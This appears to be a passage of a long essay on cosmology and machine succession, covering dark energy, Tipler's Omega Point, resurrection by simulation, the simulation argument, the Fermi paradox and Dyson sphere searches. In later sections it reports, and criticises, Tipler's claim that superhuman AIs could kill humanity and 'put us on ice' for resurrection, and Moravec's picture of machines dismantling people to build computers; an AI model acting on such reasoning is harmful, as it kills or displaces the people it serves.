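Cosmologists disagree about the result. Schilling quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as "very convinced". When George Efstathiou of Cambridge was told that the odds of a fluke were 1 in 50,000, he said his confidence that the team's interpretation was wrong was higher than that. Those odds account only for chance, not for a hidden error in one of the sets of measurements. Such an error matters here because the signal comes from combining DESI's map with other data, according to Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026).

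In 2025, researchers at Yonsei University in Seoul posed a more radical challenge than DESI's when they re-analysed the evidence and suggested that the expansion is not speeding up at all today. Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, and Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) report that it is. The results of 2026 have not settled whether dark energy changes. Space Daily describes one that moved part of the evidence back towards a constant. In September, a catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovae moved the evidence towards change, according to Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*. In November, Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reported that the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey do not quite fit the standard theory.

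Even firm proof that dark energy has weakened would not establish how it will change in the future. It could level off, thin out forever, vanish or become negative. It could also grow stronger if w fell below −1. The expansion would then tear apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms within a finite time, an ending cosmologists call the Big Rip.

| Dark energy in the far future | Galaxies within reach | Endless cooling | Final collapse |
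|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | Limited | No | No |
| Thins out, but acceleration continues | Limited | Yes | No |
| Fades until acceleration stops | No fixed limit | Yes | Only if matter is dense enough |
| Becomes negative | Limited by the time left | No | Yes |
| Grows stronger | Limited | No | No |

### What a recollapse would restore of Tipler's scheme

In 2025 the physicists Hoang Nhan Luu, Yu-Cheng Qiu and Henry Tye published a model in which the universe eventually collapses. They explained the signs of weakening dark energy by combining a very light field, whose energy is fading, with a cosmological constant that is probably negative. Today the field outweighs the constant and drives the acceleration. As the field fades, the negative constant becomes dominant and makes the universe contract. With their best-fitting values, the universe lasts about 33 billion years in total,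 of which about 20 billion remain.

A collapse like this would restore the end of time that Tipler's scheme needs and, if space shrank unevenly enough, its source of unlimited energy. It would also meet a requirement of his proof by ending the universe long before any black hole formed from a star could evaporate. It would ruin Dyson's scheme, because he found no way to fit endless thought into a collapsing universe.

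But Tipler needs space to be finite, so that life can fill it and light can circle it. In the older models only a finite universe collapsed, but negative dark energy makes an infinite one collapse too, so a recollapse would not show that space is finite. Ord adds that if space is finite, the evidence strongly suggests it is much larger than the part we can observe.

Life would also run out of time to spread. Tipler's simulation allowed about 10¹⁸ years of expansion, 50 million times as long as this model leaves before the end. Measured on today's scale, a signal sent now would cover at most one light year a year until space had shrunk back to its present size. By then it would have covered less than 20 billion light years, under half the radius of the observable universe, so most of the universe would still be out of contact when the final heating began.

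A recollapse would not remove event horizons by itself. Life would still have to steer the collapse, using machines that work without atoms, under physics that nobody has tested. The fading field might make this harder. Tipler's plan depends on the collapse switching between directions, so that light can cross the universe in every direction. As space shrinks, the energy of the field's motion can grow as fast as the energy of shear, which can stop the switching.

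## Recreating the dead and replaying history by simulation

Tipler expected computers near the end of a collapsing universe to bring back everyone who has ever lived. Moravec thought that minds existing long before then would replay human history out of passing interest. The two men and the philosopher Robert Nozick seem to have reached the idea independently. Moravec's *Mind Children* came out in 1988, Tipler presented his version at a symposium that November without citing the book, and Nozick's *The Examined Life* followed in 1989.

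In both Moravec's and Tipler's schemes, a computer reproduces a person's brain, body and surroundings in enough detail for the simulated person to think and feel. The minds Moravec imagines work out those details from evidence, while Tipler's final computer could recreate the dead without evidence by simulating every possible person.

### Working backwards from the evidence

Moravec imagined minds "somewhere intermediate between Sherlock Holmes and God" that would process clues in "solar-system quantities" to deduce the past in microscopic detail. They would then replay whole world histories, some faithfully, some with changes and some as pure fiction. He thought storage would be no obstacle, estimating that the world's population and its surroundings would fit into 10²⁸ bits, one part in 10²⁶ of what his rebuilt solar system could store.

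Finding enough evidence would be much harder. When a brain decays, the information in it spreads into tiny differences among huge numbers of molecules, and some of it leaves Earth as infrared light. Light that left two thousand years ago is now about two thousand light years away, and machines spreading at slightly less than light speed will never catch it.

A collapsing universe would make it easier to recover the past, because light from the whole of history would eventually reach the final minds. Tipler (1989), in *The Omega Point as Eschaton*, noted that in an infinite universe this information would scatter and never come together again. He also admitted that he had ignored the matter that blocks light, so he couldn't say how much of the past anyone could recover.

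An online post, *Resurrection through simulation*, proposes running history forward and keeping only versions that fit all the recovered evidence. But even a small gap in the evidence leaves an enormous number of versions. Suppose the evidence fixes 99.9% of the 10¹⁵ bits in someone's brain. The other 10¹² bits can still take 2 to the power of 10¹² different values, a number with about 300 billion digits. The simulators could pick one version and get someone with the right name, habits and children, but many of the private memories would be guesses. Both Moravec and Tipler thought reproducing the essential personality was enough. For people who died without leaving even a name, the simulators would have almost no evidence to use.

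### Running every possible person

Tipler's other route starts from the Bekenstein bound, the most information a region can hold. In *The Physics of Immortality*, Tipler applied it to a person of 100 kilograms inside a sphere one metre in radius:

3 × 10⁴³ × 100 × 1 = 3 × 10⁴⁵ bits

Since n bits allow 2ⁿ states, a human being has about 10^(10⁴⁵) possible states, a 1 followed by 10⁴⁵ zeros. Quantum theory rules out a machine that can exactly copy any unknown state, but it allows a separate machine for each known state. Tipler's computer would therefore make every possible state. People also become linked at the quantum level with everything they interact with, so he thought copying one person exactly might require copying the entire visible universe.

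| What the computer copies | Bits for one version | Number of possible versions |
|---|---|---|
| The memories in a brain | 10¹⁵ | 10^(3 × 10¹⁴) |
| A person, down to the quantum state | 3 × 10⁴⁵ | about 10^(10⁴⁵) |
| The visible universe | 10¹²³ | about 10^(10¹²³) |

Tipler was careless about units. His book gives figures in bits, but his essay *From 2100 to the End of Time* gives nearly the same numbers in bytes, a unit eight times as large. The essay's limit of 2 × 10⁴⁵ bytes for a person is about six times too high. The mistake hardly matters for numbers with double exponents, since converting 10^(10¹²³) bits to bytes shortens the number by only about one digit.

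Only the unlimited memory of Tipler's Omega Point could hold all these versions. By his calculation, memory grows in inverse proportion to the time left, so it reaches 10^(10¹²³) bits about 10^(−10¹²³) seconds before the end. Even running every possible set of human memories would have to wait until about 10^(−3 × 10¹⁴) seconds before the end, far closer to it than the roughly 10⁻⁴³ seconds at which present theories should fail. If the universe never collapses, this method is impossible. The visible universe could hold at most about 10¹²³ bits, while the number of possible sets of memories for a single brain has 300 trillion digits. Running them one at a time would save memory but require an equally unworkable number of steps.

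The programmer John Walker (1994), in *Tipler's Physics of Immortality*, complained that Tipler kept switching between the two routes, falling back on running every possibility whenever lost information became a problem. In *Re: The prospect of immor(t)ality*, Crosby, a member of the Extropians' mailing list, argued that people resurrected this way would be "chimeras", because the final computer couldn't know which of the many possible people had actually lived.

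*Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (Moravec, 1998) describes a library of all possible books, in which readers find a book by choosing its first letter, then its second, and so on to the end. Finding a book there takes as much work as writing it, so the library as a whole contains no information. Tipler's collection of all possible people is similar. It includes every dead husband, but the computer couldn't identify which of them a particular widow had married.

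Tipler replied that in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, everyone who could exist does exist in some branch of reality. He thought the resurrected wouldn't care which branch they came from. Sandberg, answering Crosby, similarly asked what the chimeras would think of their lives. The chimeras might well be content, but that wouldn't reunite anyone with the people they had lost. Tipler conceded that if the right branch matters, some information about it has to survive.

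### Why anyone would do it

The minds Moravec imagined would be so powerful and last so long that "rare infinitesimal flickers of interest" would be enough for them to replay history an astronomical number of times. Minds that are interested in history need not be kind, and a faithful replay would include every famine and massacre. This didn't trouble Moravec, who argued in his 1998 essay that every possible world is real to its inhabitants whether or not anyone simulates it. He wrote that people who simulate suffering merely look on, and are not necessarily more wicked than novelists with unhappy characters.

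Tipler promised the dead a good life that never ends, which is much more than a replay. In 1989 he wrote that he couldn't say whether the final minds would choose to simulate the dead. By 1994 he thought they would, partly because life must seek total knowledge, including knowledge of its past, to survive. That might be a reason to reconstruct history from evidence, but it is a poor reason to simulate every possible person, because a list of everything that could have happened doesn't show what did. The need for knowledge also doesn't explain why the final minds would keep people alive afterwards, which Tipler treated as a separate question.

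He answered it with game theory and economics. Like Moravec's case for honest Exes, his argument relies on repeated dealings. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had found that players in repeated games do well by cooperating and punishing only those who have just cheated them. Tipler added that helping others also makes sense for them whenever it takes few resources. Near the Omega Point, all minds could expect to interact infinitely often, and reviving humanity would take a tiny share of their computing power. He therefore expected them to revive people out of "cheap" altruism. He used the economist Gary Becker's definition of an altruist as someone who becomes happier when another person does.

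At most, this shows that the final minds would treat one another well. The dead, like newcomers among the Exes, would have nothing to bargain with. Tipler himself says that simulated people could neither pay for their immortality nor enforce it. Becker's definition of altruism gives no reason to expect it in these minds. That resurrecting people would take few resources is no reason to expect good treatment either, because deleting or tormenting them would take just as few.

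Tipler argued that the final minds could reform Hitler. He cited the "Rotten Kid Theorem", under which a selfish child will treat the rest of the family well if a parent, assumed to be generous, controls the money.

### Whether the copy is the person

The philosopher Antony Flew objected that even a perfect replica of a dead person would be someone else. He said that rewarding the replica for what the dead person did would be as unfair as rewarding one identical twin for what the other did.

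Tipler answered with quantum mechanics, in which two atoms in the same state are so alike that exchanging them changes nothing. This has measurable effects. Take two containers, each with a cubic metre of gas at atmospheric pressure. If the gases differ in any way, an ideal device could extract

2PV ln 2 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁵ joules

as they mix, where P is the pressure and V the volume of each container. That would run a 40-watt bulb for an hour. If the gases are identical, it could extract nothing. Tipler concluded that two people in the same quantum state are the same person.

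Physics shows that nobody can tell two identical molecules apart, but they are still two molecules, and a tank with twice as many contains twice as much gas. Walker asked what would happen if a computer ran a perfect simulation of him while he was still alive. If his consciousness would not extend to the machine then, he saw no reason why it should after he had been dead for a long time.

The quantum argument doesn't help Moravec either, because nobody could infer a person's exact quantum state from historical evidence. Tipler also gave it up when he accepted a copy of the essential personality. Both men therefore rely on the assumption that a person is a pattern. Tipler supported this by pointing out that the body constantly replaces its atoms, so only a pattern lasts even during life. But in a living person, each brain state causes the next. A copy made from evidence has at least an indirect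 causal link to the original through the traces the person left, while a copy that appears because the computer is running every possibility has almost none. Tipler claimed that enough continuity would survive even if the final minds knew only that human beings had used DNA.

According to Tipler, Flew conceded at a 1990 colloquium at Tulane that if such copies really were going to exist, it would be reasonable to extend the word "person" to cover them and to care about their future as one's own. Tipler took this to mean that only the physics remained in dispute. But people could adopt the new usage and still wonder whether they themselves would wake up.

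### Extinction as a delay

Belief in resurrection makes the succession of humans by machines seem much less terrible. In 1989 Tipler wrote that, apart from the deaths of individuals, the extinction of humanity is an evil only for "a racist value system". His 1994 book changed "racist" to "limited". He thought extinction was necessary for endless progress, because human brains can hold and understand only so much. Resurrection would make up for the individual deaths, and the dead wouldn't notice the wait. Moravec likewise thought that the people his bubble of Mind absorbed would be "more secure in their existence" as simulations, because powerful minds would value them.

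In 2024 Horgan asked Tipler whether he worried that AI might destroy humanity. Tipler said that superhuman AIs could exterminate people if they wanted to, but would know that they could resurrect the people they killed, and would see the killing as "putting us on ice until they've sorted things out." He added that anyone who kills a person and can resurrect them has a moral obligation to do so.

By this reasoning, every murder committed by a human is also only a temporary death. But an obligation to restore the dead doesn't make killing acceptable. A machine that believed Tipler would have less reason to spare people than one that thought death was permanent. The machines would also have to be right about the end of the universe, and still be willing to restore the dead when it came. If they were wrong, the deaths would be permanent.

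### From replays to the simulation argument

If history happens once and later minds replay it N times, so well that the people in the replays can't tell, only one in N + 1 of these histories is the original. Moravec concluded at the end of *Pigs in Cyberspace* that the present moment "almost certainly is" a replay, and that most likely it never happened physically at all.

He assumed that such minds will exist, that they will replay human history often, and that the people in the replays will be conscious. His conclusion also undermines his evidence, because he estimated the power of future minds from the number of atoms in the solar system, and those atoms may not be real if the present is simulated.

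Bostrom, then at Yale, turned the first two assumptions into open questions. Bostrom (2001), in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, considered "posthuman" civilizations, ones with mature technology, and the "ancestor-simulations" they might run of their own past. *The Philosophical Quarterly* published the paper in 2003. Let f be the share of civilizations like ours that become posthuman, and N the average number of ancestor-simulations that each of those runs. If a simulation contains as many people as a real history, and simulated people are conscious, then the simulated share of all people with experiences like ours is

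fN / (fN + 1)

Suppose that only one civilization in a thousand becomes posthuman, but that each of those runs a million simulations. Then fN is 1,000, and 99.9% of such people live in simulations. Bostrom argued that someone who knew this, and had no other evidence, should be 99.9% confident of being one of them. The share is small only if f or N is extremely small, so at least one of three statements must be true:

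1. Civilizations like ours almost always die out before they become posthuman.
2. Posthuman civilizations almost never run ancestor-simulations.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

Moravec asserted the third statement. Bostrom claimed only that at least one of the three is true, and his popular summary, *The Simulation Argument*, says that the argument "does not purport to demonstrate that you are in a simulation". His abstract is aimed at transhumanists who expect their descendants to run ancestor-simulations. He argued that there is no significant chance of this unless they are already living in a simulation.

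Bostrom's version is also less vulnerable to the problem with Moravec's evidence, because anyone who doubts the argument on the grounds that the observed universe might be simulated already takes the third statement seriously. Bostrom's version also doesn't require anything like Tipler's infinite computer. Bostrom used an estimate from Bradbury's manuscript that a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² operations a second. He calculated that such a machine could simulate the entire mental history of humankind by using less than a millionth of its power for one second, since it would need to simulate only minds and what they notice.

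When Horgan asked whether we live in a simulation, Tipler answered "Of course", but he counts any reality governed by physical laws as a simulation, and he considers the programmer to be the singularity that bounds the universe.

The second statement depends on the same question of motive that Tipler tried to settle with game theory. Posthuman civilizations might refuse to replay history because of the suffering in it. But the statement holds only if nearly all of them refuse, because a single civilization with the passing interest Moravec described could create more simulated people than had ever lived in the real histories of all the others.

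## Whether the empty sky counts against machine expansion

If machines can cross a galaxy as easily as these schemes suppose, somebody else's machines should have reached Earth long ago. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950, "Where are they?" In 1975 the astronomer Michael Hart calculated how long the crossing would take and concluded that nobody else exists in the galaxy. According to Gizmodo's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox II*, he found that starships at a tenth of light speed could cross the galaxy in 650,000 years, or in two million if each colony paused to establish itself before building more ships. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) gives 1 to 100 million years for such an expansion and about ten billion years for the age of the galaxy's thin disc, which is long enough for even the slowest expansion in that range to have happened a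 hundred times over.

### Tipler's inference and the replies

Hart's colonists were living beings, so a critic could answer that the trip is too hard for them. In *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*, Tipler (1980) removed this objection by replacing the colonists with von Neumann probes. He took the absence of such probes as proof that the galaxy has no other civilization able to build them. Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler in 1981 when he cut off the next year's funding for NASA's search for alien signals.

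The conclusion also mattered for Tipler's cosmology, in which life must fill the universe and steer its collapse or die out. If nobody else is going to do this, life's future depends on whether machines leave Earth before some disaster destroys their makers. By 2007 Tipler had softened his position. He still thought intelligent life was very rare, but argued that in an accelerating universe it must have evolved several times within the visible region.

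The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983, in "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence". In their model of colonization from two years earlier, which Drake (1985) compares to the diffusion of a gas, the frontier moves much more slowly than the ships. Probes that never stop copying themselves would not be held back in this way, so Sagan and Newman suggested that they are absent because they are too dangerous to build. One tonne of machinery would equal the mass of all the stars in the Milky Way after only about 126 doublings. They argued that any civilization wise enough to last would foresee this, refuse to build such machines and destroy any that others built.

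This explanation works only if there are almost no exceptions. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord similarly argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that if only 99% of civilizations destroyed themselves, the puzzle would remain. A few careful civilizations could perhaps police the reckless ones, but to catch every probe in the galaxy they would have to be almost everywhere themselves, and we don't see them either.

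Freitas (1985), in *There Is No Fermi Paradox*, called Tipler's argument a sophism, although he had designed a self-copying probe himself. The argument assumes that if aliens exist, their machines are probably in the solar system, and that if the machines are here, we would probably have noticed them. Nobody has searched the solar system well enough to be sure of the second assumption. A small, quiet probe on an asteroid could easily have escaped notice, although we would have noticed Moravec's machines because they would have turned the asteroid into a computer.

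### A filter between dead matter and expansion

Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, asked what the empty sky implies about our own future. He listed nine steps from dead matter to a visible expansion: a suitable star system, molecules that reproduce, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with large brains, our present stage, and the expansion itself. As far as anyone can see, nothing around the billion trillion stars in our past has completed all nine. At least some of the steps must therefore be much harder than they look, and Hanson called the combined obstacle the Great Filter. If all nine were equally hard, a success rate of about 1 in 215 at each would be low enough to explain the empty sky.

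Our prospects depend on where the hard steps are. If they are behind us, we have been very lucky and may have a large future, but if they are ahead, something nearly always stops civilizations like ours. Hanson concluded that evidence of life elsewhere would probably be bad news, because it would make the early steps look easier.

Machines replacing their makers is a poor candidate for the Great Filter, because machines that destroyed their makers and then spread would be as visible as any other colonists. The empty sky is therefore evidence that the survivors, whether machines or their makers, rarely expand visibly, but it gives little evidence about how often such replacement happens.

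Hanson looked for hard steps in Earth's past by considering how long each one took. Suppose a thief has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. The thief almost always fails. In the rare cases of success, the last three locks take 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours on average, although the fifth is a hundred times harder than the third. When all the steps are completed before a deadline, the hard ones take about the same time on average, however hard they are. The fossil record shows roughly five equal periods between major changes, which is what several hard steps in the past would produce. Hanson admitted complications, such as the long wait for oxygen to build up in the air.

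*SIA doomsday* argues from our own existence that the filter is more likely to be ahead. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), we should favour theories on which more people exist in our position. Suppose an early filter would let one planet in a million reach our stage, while a late filter would let a thousand in a million reach it and then stop them all. If both theories start out equally likely, SIA makes the late filter a thousand times more probable than the early one. But SIA also favours almost any other theory that implies more observers, so many philosophers distrust it.

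### How surprising an empty galaxy is

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord deny that the empty sky needs much explanation. Estimates of the number of civilizations usually multiply a chain of factors, such as the chance that life begins on a suitable planet, using a single best guess for each. Sandberg and his colleagues give a simple example of how badly this can mislead. Take nine factors, each of which could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If each is set to its average of 0.1, the chance per star is one in a billion, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars should contain 100 civilizations, which makes an empty galaxy seem impossible. But if the calculation uses the whole range of each factor, about 21% of the possible galaxies are empty, because a few very small factors are enough to make the product tiny.

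The real uncertainties are far larger, especially about how often life begins, where serious estimates differ by many powers of ten. Taking these into account, "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" puts the probability that we are alone at 53% to 99.6% for the galaxy and 39% to 85% for the observable universe.

They also reject Hanson's reason for pessimism, arguing that an empty sky should mostly change our minds about the factors we know least about, which are in the distant past. Someone who already thought that life might almost never begin has little reason to become more afraid of the future. This reply works as long as the early steps really are that uncertain. If biologists found that life starts easily, Hanson's worry would return.

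### Loud aliens and a deadline

Hanson later built a model in which expanding civilizations exist but have not reached us yet. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, call aliens loud if they expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy, and quiet otherwise. They call the loud aliens in their simplest model "grabby".

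The argument begins with the hard steps. If advanced life needs n of them, the chance that it has appeared by time t grows as

tⁿ

With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance of producing advanced life. Small stars burn for trillions of years, so most advanced life should appear long after today, and humans look strangely early. They stop looking early only if there were fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than about 50 billion years. Hanson and his colleagues explain our early arrival by proposing that loud aliens will eventually fill the universe and prevent newcomers from evolving, so anyone who sees an empty sky has to appear before then.

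The model has three parameters, each of which they say can be estimated to within roughly a factor of four:

- The number of hard steps comes from the history of life on Earth.
- The rate at which loud civilizations appear comes from assuming that our own date is typical among their dates of origin.
- The speed of expansion comes from the fact that we see none of them.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that loud civilizations already hold 40–50% of the volume of the universe, and that our descendants could meet them in 200 million to two billion years.

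We could fail to see so many aliens because light from a fast expansion arrives only shortly before the expansion does. Ignoring the growth of space, a civilization that starts D light years away and spreads at a fraction v of light speed is visible for

D × (1/v − 1)

years before it arrives. From a billion light years away, an expansion at half of light speed gives a billion years of warning. At 99%, the speed of Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes, it gives ten million. An empty sky is therefore strong evidence against slow expansions nearby and weak evidence against very fast ones far away.

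The model can't be used to confirm that such aliens exist, because the empty sky is one of its inputs. It also implies that quiet neighbours are unlikely. If loud civilizations develop from quiet ones, we should expect even one other quiet civilization in the galaxy's whole history only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilizations become loud.

### Looking for waste heat

Astronomers can check part of this by looking for waste heat from machines that run on starlight. On Nikolai Kardashev's scale, a Type II civilization uses the whole output of a star, and a Type III civilization uses most of the starlight in a galaxy. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015) searched for Type III civilizations with WISE, a satellite that mapped the sky at four infrared wavelengths from 3.4 to 22 micrometres.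 They looked at other galaxies because, if Hart was right, each galaxy should be either full or empty.

Astronomers removed artefacts and foreground objects from 202,851 extended sources, inspected images of the 75,846 that remained, and ended with 563 unusually red ones. Of the roughly 100,000 galaxies that WISE could resolve, none turned more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared heat. Fifty were bright enough for the share to exceed 50%, among them Arp 220, a dusty galaxy full of young stars. Dust warmed by stars looks much like warm machinery, so a galaxy where machines capture half the starlight could still be among the fifty.

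The survey is a weaker test of intergalactic expansion than its size suggests. The galaxies it resolved are relatively near, and machines spreading between galaxies at close to light speed would arrive here soon after we could first see them. At 99% of light speed, an expansion that began 100 million light years away would be visible for only about a million years before it reached us. The survey is much better at finding civilizations that fill their own galaxy and stop, or that spread slowly to others.

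In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) searched for partial Dyson spheres around nearby stars. They combined data from WISE, the Gaia satellite and the 2MASS infrared survey, and compared the stars with 220,745 models of how a partly covered star would look.

| Requirement | Stars left |
|---|---|
| Within 300 parsecs, about 1,000 light years | 5 million |
| Detected at 12 and 22 micrometres | 320,000 |
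| Brightness fits a star with a partial sphere | 11,243 |
| No surrounding nebula, according to a neural network | 5,732 |
| No other sign of a natural cause, such as a young star | 5,137 |
| Clear signal at both wavelengths | 368 |
| Clean images on inspection | 7 |

All seven candidate stars are M dwarfs, small red stars around which astronomers have rarely found warm dust. Suazo and colleagues warned that it was too early to attribute the excess heat to Dyson spheres.

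Galaxies behind the stars now look like the best explanation for the candidate Dyson spheres' extra heat. Radio observations traced the heat from candidate G to an active galaxy more than five arcseconds from the star. The James Webb Space Telescope observed candidates D and E in 2025, and Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found that the extra heat came from distant galaxies about one arcsecond from each star. A Dyson sphere of the proposed temperature would have been less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across, too small to explain heat that far from the star. WISE had blurred star and galaxy together because its resolution at these wavelengths is only 6 to 12 arcseconds.

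Suazo and colleagues expected background galaxies to affect only about two stars, because they counted only the roughly 200,000 stars with clear signals at both wavelengths. But some of those stars may be in the group only because a background galaxy supplied the signal. Applying the same rate to all five million stars gives about 60 cases. Zackrisson and colleagues consider that figure too high, since other checks would remove many of those cases.

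In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) found strong evidence of background objects for candidates B and C and suggestive evidence for A. That leaves F. They found no clear contaminant for it, but they found none for D or E either, so this is little evidence in favour of F. In *Project Hephaistos*, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) examined the seven stars and three similar ones, and found that all ten were ordinary M dwarfs.

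### What the searches could have missed

Project Hephaistos searched about one in 50,000 of the Milky Way's stars and could detect only structures at 100–700 K that block at least a tenth of a star's light. If an expansion like Tipler's had swept through the galaxy, there would be signs of it in our own solar system, so a search of this kind mainly tests for civilizations that remain around their own stars.

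Temperature severely limits infrared searches. A warm object radiates most strongly at a wavelength, in micrometres, of about 2,900 divided by its temperature in kelvin. At 300 K that is about 10 micrometres, well within WISE's range, but at 30 K it is 97, and the longest wavelength WISE measured was 22. At 22 micrometres, a 30 K shell would be almost 40,000 times fainter than a 300 K shell with the same total power. Sandberg's swarm at 395 K would stand out around a nearby star, but a Matrioshka brain whose outermost shell was close to the temperature of space would not. If the brain hid its star completely, Gaia would not have listed the star.

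Efficiency alone doesn't hide a civilization, because even the most efficient computer has to radiate the energy it collects, unless it stores it. To stay dark, a civilization has to leave most starlight uncollected. Hanson's frontier colonists might do that because they are in a hurry, but Moravec's Exes, who compete for all available matter, would have a strong reason to collect it. A civilization that slept until the universe grew colder could also be dark, if it let the stars burn unused.

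*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) accepts that loud Type III civilizations are rare or absent, but argues that machines could still be spreading quietly. It recommends searching for objects as well as heat. For example, it cites Davies and Wagner's proposal to look for alien artefacts in detailed images of the Moon.

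## How cosmic stakes made succession look like destiny

If no other civilization has spread through the galaxy, machines from Earth may be the first to do so. Several of the writers who predicted this also welcomed it, although some expected it to end the human species. They gave five main reasons. First, the Earth will not last, and only machines can leave it. Second, whoever uses matter best will win the competition for the universe. Third, the laws of physics require intelligent life to take control of everything. Fourth, a single species counts for little beside a universe full of minds. Fifth, turning lifeless matter into thinking matter is the purpose of intelligence, or even of the universe.

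Tipler and Moravec often combined several of these reasons, each of which looks weaker on its own. Together, the reasons made a fact about the Sun or about competition seem to support a judgement about what people should want.

### A doomed Earth

Tipler (2015) gives the plainest version of the survival argument in *AI's Will Save Us All*. "The Earth is doomed," he wrote, because the Sun will one day engulf it. He argued that no animal can live away from the Earth but AIs can, so only AIs and uploaded humans will settle space. People who stay behind can join them whenever they like, but when the end is near, anyone still alive who wants to survive "will have no choice but to become a human download". The new uploads can then upload the rest of the biosphere.

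Moravec also worried about nearer dangers. He mentioned ice ages, incurable diseases and a large comet or meteor to Platt, and said that sooner or later "something big will come along that we cannot deal with." He thought people could survive such disasters only by changing themselves fundamentally.

The Sun's aging is a poor reason to hurry into building successors. The Sun will take more than seven billion years to swell to the size of the Earth's orbit. Its slow brightening will make the Earth too hot for complex life much sooner, but probably not for at least several hundred million years. If people have 500 million years left, a century spent deciding whether to build successors, and what kind, is one five-millionth of that time.

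People disagree about whether anything so distant matters today. The philosopher Thomas Nagel claimed that nothing billions of years from now matters to us now. Klee argued that it does matter if the laws of physics will wipe out humanity. He complained that Ćirković, in a reply to him, had mostly ignored this question and instead claimed that technology could solve the problems of interstellar travel already or soon. If Klee is right, people have a reason to care about leaving the Earth eventually, but they still have plenty of time to do it.

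Moravec's comets and diseases could come at any time, so they are a better reason to hurry. But natural disasters that kill everyone must be rare. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If nature had a chance r of wiping it out in each century, its chance of lasting this long would be

(1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰

For r = 1/1,000, that is 5%, so the real risk is probably lower, though the estimate is rough, partly because only survivors can make it. Waiting a century probably adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of natural extinction. If another century of work would make the machines safer by more than that, waiting improves humanity's chances. Dangers that people create, such as nuclear war, could be much greater than the natural ones and might change this conclusion, but badly designed machines are also among those dangers.

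Even if only machines can make the journey between the stars, it doesn't follow that only machines will live there afterwards. Tipler's own scheme allows a probe to assemble biological humans when it arrives.

Tipler promised that AIs would save "us all" because he counted an upload as the same person. If a copy is somebody else, life survives but the people of Earth do not. He made a similar switch in *From 2100 to the End of Time*, where he first says that humanity's "mind children" must fill the universe "if they are to survive", and later concludes that the laws of physics "require us to survive".

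Tipler saw no reason to fear these mind children. Citing the psychologist Steven Pinker, he said that violence declines as technological civilization advances, and he expected AIs to be peaceful because they would not be born into tribes. With the whole universe to expand into, they would "leave the Earth, and never look back", much as most of humanity left the East African Rift Valley. But the same essay suggests that AIs might take the Moon and Mars apart, and machines that did so would have no obvious reason to spare the Earth. The prediction that they would never look back also conflicts with Tipler's expectation that they would raise the dead.

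### Mosquitoes and a rolling boulder

Moravec argued mainly from competition. He wrote that once machines have neighbours on every side, success depends on using matter "in ever more refined and useful forms", and that human minds are too cumbersome to keep up. The Center for Future Consciousness (2023) quotes his view that the future belongs to "wild" intelligences, "those beyond our constraints".

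He told Platt that progress is "inflicted on people" just as natural evolution is, and that people like him could influence it about as much as mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder. Yet he gave his forecast a probability of "at least 50 percent", which allowed for other outcomes.

Moravec also described the process as a series of free choices. Customers would buy a robot that cleans the house, then one that learns, then one that claims to be conscious, and finally one intelligent enough to explain why they shouldn't do something they want. "All I'm suggesting is that we give people a choice," he said. When Platt asked about people who didn't want this progress, Moravec said they would get used to it.

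Nobody in this story chooses whether machines should replace humanity. Each customer decides only whether to buy a robot, and those who refuse still live in the world that the buyers create. People could make the larger choice together through laws, which Moravec himself considered decisive. If he was right, people have much more influence over the outcome than mosquitoes have over a boulder.

Competition forces the outcome only if nobody can restrain the competitors. Even then, predicting who will win doesn't show that the winners will be good, so anyone who welcomes them needs a separate reason to think so. In Hanson's model of the frontier, which rests on much the same reasoning as Moravec's, the winners are colonists who spend almost everything they have on speed.

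One of Moravec's reasons was that the robots will be "a continuation of us". He said they would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. But parents grow old and die whether or not they have children. In Moravec's scenario, the machines take people's bodies apart to make computers, and the people of Earth might have lived on if the machines had left the planet alone.

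Moravec's other reason was that humans had become boring. "More millennia of the same old human soap opera?" he asked Platt. He thought people had already exhausted most of the interesting possibilities and that machines would have better stories. That is a matter of taste, and people who like the soap opera aren't mistaken about the future. According to Platt, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum considered *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and Penrose twice called some of Moravec's ideas "horrific".

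### What physics would have to require

Tipler wrote that the laws of physics "require" our uploaded descendants to take control of the universe, because only intelligent life could steer its final collapse and biological life could not survive the heat. In *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity*, Tipler (2012) applied this argument to the singularity, a rapid increase in machine intelligence to far beyond the human level, and concluded that it is certain to happen and to be good.

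Much of this necessity is conditional. If Tipler's physics is right, life has to control the universe to last forever, just as a person needs a boat to row across a lake. It doesn't follow that anyone will cross the lake. To remove the condition, Tipler has to prove that life must last forever.

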